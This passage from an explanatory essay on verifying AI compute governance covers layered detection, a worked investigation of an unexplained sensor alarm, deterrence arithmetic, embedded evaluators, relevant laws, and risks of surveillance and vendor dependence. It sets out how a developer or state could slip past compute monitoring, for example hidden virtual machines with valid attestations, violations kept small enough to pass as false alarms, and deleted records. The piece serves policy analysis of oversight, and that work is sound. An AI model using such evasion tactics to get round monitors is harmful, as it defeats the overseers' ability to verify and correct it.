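Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. If each had a separate 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six missed it would be less than 2%. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend heavily on someone who knows about the violation, so a small group that keeps its secret could defeat all three. Taps and sensors could also fail together, since both may rely on the same trusted computers to analyse their data. If the first three acted as one layer, and taps and sensors as another, the chance of missing the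 violation would rise to 12.5%.

The layers can also strengthen one another. A company that wants to defeat its chips' security needs people to find a flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect the protection that potential whistleblowers provide to weaken as AI does more of the engineering, although people may still build the data centres and run the organisations.

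A company could watch for employees who contact the regulator. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending all relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. If every visit lasts the same length of time, the company cannot tell who reported something. The parties can also agree on the questions beforehand, which limits how many trade secrets an employee might reveal.

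Programmes of this kind could start now because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the on-chip and off-chip layers could probably be circumvented until much more research and testing had been done, and Kimpson's experiments on power use suggest the same. A regulator starting today would have to rely mainly on people, with the technical layers making their work easier.

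### An alarm and its investigation

In August, sensors at the example site flag unfamiliar work on 200 GPUs between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. on three nights. Every attestation from those nights is valid, as the regulator would expect if a hidden virtual machine had done the work.

The alarm does not show that anyone trained a model, because Kimpson's detector reacted just as strongly to undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the same rate across 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The regulator would have to ignore most isolated alarms and look for groups of them. Two hundred alarms at once are unlikely to be independent accidents, though a software update could cause them all.

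Baker and colleagues propose increasingly forceful responses to unclear evidence, starting with a request for an explanation. The company says its engineers ran a memory test and forgot to declare it. The regulator then starts a focused investigation, in which inspectors watch the engineers repeat the test on the same GPUs, compare its power pattern with the August recordings, and interview the technicians separately. So far, the inspectors have seen the test program and the power readings but no customer's data.

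The pattern matches the first two nights but not the third. The regulator can now ask for more intrusive access, such as letting the isolated machines examine files the company normally keeps private. It could also have the 200 GPUs switched off while it investigates. Suppose the company cooperates, but the server has already deleted its records of the third night.

Compute accounting can still limit what might have happened. In two hours, 200 GPUs can perform at most 1.44 × 10²¹ operations, about one seven-hundredth of the 10²⁴ threshold, so the unexplained work could not have been a large training run. It could still have been misuse of M, because the same computing power could, at full speed, let a model of 70 billion parameters process about ten billion tokens without safeguard S.

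The regulator should report what it established separately from what it could not rule out. The company broke its duty to declare the test and failed to keep records, and it may have served M without S. A partial penalty, better record-keeping and closer checks at night would be reasonable responses. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for an investigation procedure that always ends by identifying either a technical error or malice. That aim is useful, but missing records can make it impossible to meet, so the parties should agree in advance what happens when the evidence remains unclear.

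### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

The regulator, like the verifier in Cankaya's low-trust system, can rely on deterrence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If the gain from a violation is $10 million and the penalty is $100 million, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter it. Detection also becomes more likely the longer a violation lasts, since a 5% chance each week gives a 93% chance over 52 weeks.

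Requiring the company to keep its records can further raise the chance of detecting cheating, because the regulator can examine them again years later with better software, and the company cannot know what that software will find. Baker and colleagues also suggest publishing some of the tests so that experts can look for flaws, and keeping others secret so that a cheat cannot prepare for them.

False alarms weaken this argument. A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* objected that deterrence works only if an alarm means cheating. If most alarms are mistakes, a cheat can keep its violations small enough to look like the usual errors and wait for the inspectors to stop taking alarms seriously. If 100,000 checks a year produce 1,000 false alarms and 50 real ones, fewer than one alarm in 20 is real, and inspectors who lack time to investigate them all will miss some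 of the violations.

Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of a confirmed finding. If a violation has a 40% chance of raising an alarm, but inspectors can confirm only one real alarm in five, the company has an 8% chance of paying the penalty. In the example above, its expected penalty would be $8 million, less than its gain. Better records and faster investigations could help more than extra sensors, which might produce more false alarms than the inspectors could handle.

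Deterrence also requires a penalty that the cheater fears and the verifier is willing to impose. A regulator can fine a company, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating may not fear any penalty its rivals could credibly threaten. With such a state, the verifier needs to detect the violation early enough to respond before the advantage becomes permanent.

### Customers, regulators and rival states

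The hospital has the easiest task because it needs evidence only about its own answers and, if the model runs on a large cloud company's servers, the developer does not control the hardware. An attested server and signed answers, with an occasional recomputation or zero-knowledge proof, may be enough. A contract can set the penalty, and the hospital can switch to another supplier.

A regulator usually faces a company that controls its own hardware, but unlike the hospital, the regulator has the legal power to demand records, question employees and send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Attestation and sensors can cover the time between visits.

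Some developers have let in outside experts without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

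Inspectors inside a company can ask questions that automated tests don't cover, and they may notice a project missing from the company's declarations. But they can examine only a small part of the company's work. Attestation could help them monitor more of it. For example, an evaluator who confirmed in January that the company's list of jobs was complete could use signed records to follow those jobs between visits.

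A recent Anthropic announcement shows why such access helps verify that something did not happen. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. He said smaller research projects would continue.

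No single attestation could prove this delay. A signed report can show that a particular chip was serving a model in December, but the claim covers every chip the company owns or rents. If Anthropic publishes a hash of the new model's first saved state in January, this will show that the file existed by then, but it could also have existed in December. Full compute accounting would be better evidence if the parties had agreed where small research ends and pretraining begins. For now, the most practical check would be for embedded evaluators to examine the job schedule and talk to the engineers. A large training run would be hard to hide from them because it would occupy many chips and involve many people.

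Verification is hardest between rival states, because the state under inspection may control the data centre, the staff and even the chip manufacturer. The verifier would need several layers of checks, and each side would need equipment it trusts. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre that both sides can inspect, perhaps in a neutral country, to run private checks on each other's work. An international agency might run the inspections, because states may fear that a rival's inspectors would steal secrets. But as Baker and colleagues note, an agency would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

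Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They think states could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited success in verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons, because these weapons move around and states will not want rivals to examine them.

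### Law and official proposals

The best-known American rules on large training runs rely on what companies report. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers above the same threshold. It requires transparency and incident reports, and it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither requires hardware attestation, but a signed record could help a developer or the state show whether a statement was true.

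The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, comes closer. It identifies computing power as one of the most promising ways to verify what AI developers do, and considers both tracking chips and changing their designs. Attestation built into chips would fit the second approach, but the brief is not binding.

Researchers have gone further than lawmakers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a framework by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes hardware attestation, short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample chips. The framework's designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

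A law could start more narrowly by requiring developers to use a public registry of audited systems, like the one Reuel and colleagues sketched. The registry would give customers and regulators useful evidence without requiring full compute accounting, though it would not reveal undeclared work. The law should also specify who approves updates and how quickly, or a company might delay a security patch to avoid losing its approval.

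### Surveillance, power and dependence on vendors

A system that can search for questions about weapons can also search for political opinions. Gloria Z regards mass surveillance in the name of AI safety as one of the worst possible outcomes, and argues that regulators should control how a service handles data instead of reading the data themselves. The approved software could pass suspicious conversations to another private system for a decision, and customers could prove their age without revealing their identity. Attestation would show that the service followed these rules, and could also let outsiders check that a government was not using AI to spy on people.

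This protection depends on who writes safeguard S. If a government secretly orders the company to search for critics, attestation will still show that the approved search is running. People outside the government therefore need to be able to read the filter's exact instructions, not just a log of their hashes.

Verification can also concentrate power, especially when the same equipment can switch off the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also suggest a licensing system in which the company's own designated chips issue the licences, and the verifier can see every licence but cannot refuse one.

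Limiting the rules to large amounts of computing power protects smaller users. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have as much computing power as 33 H100s. A rule that covered a few dozen AI chips would therefore also have to cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues also advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews, because governments could use them for many other purposes.

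A law that accepts only attested hardware would strengthen the few companies that make it. A government with influence over one of them might be able to withdraw a rival's certificates as well as forge evidence. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers from one country. Open chip designs and root keys held by several parties would reduce this dependence. A regulator could also accept recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof instead of a particular vendor's signature, so a company with other chips could still show it was following the rules.
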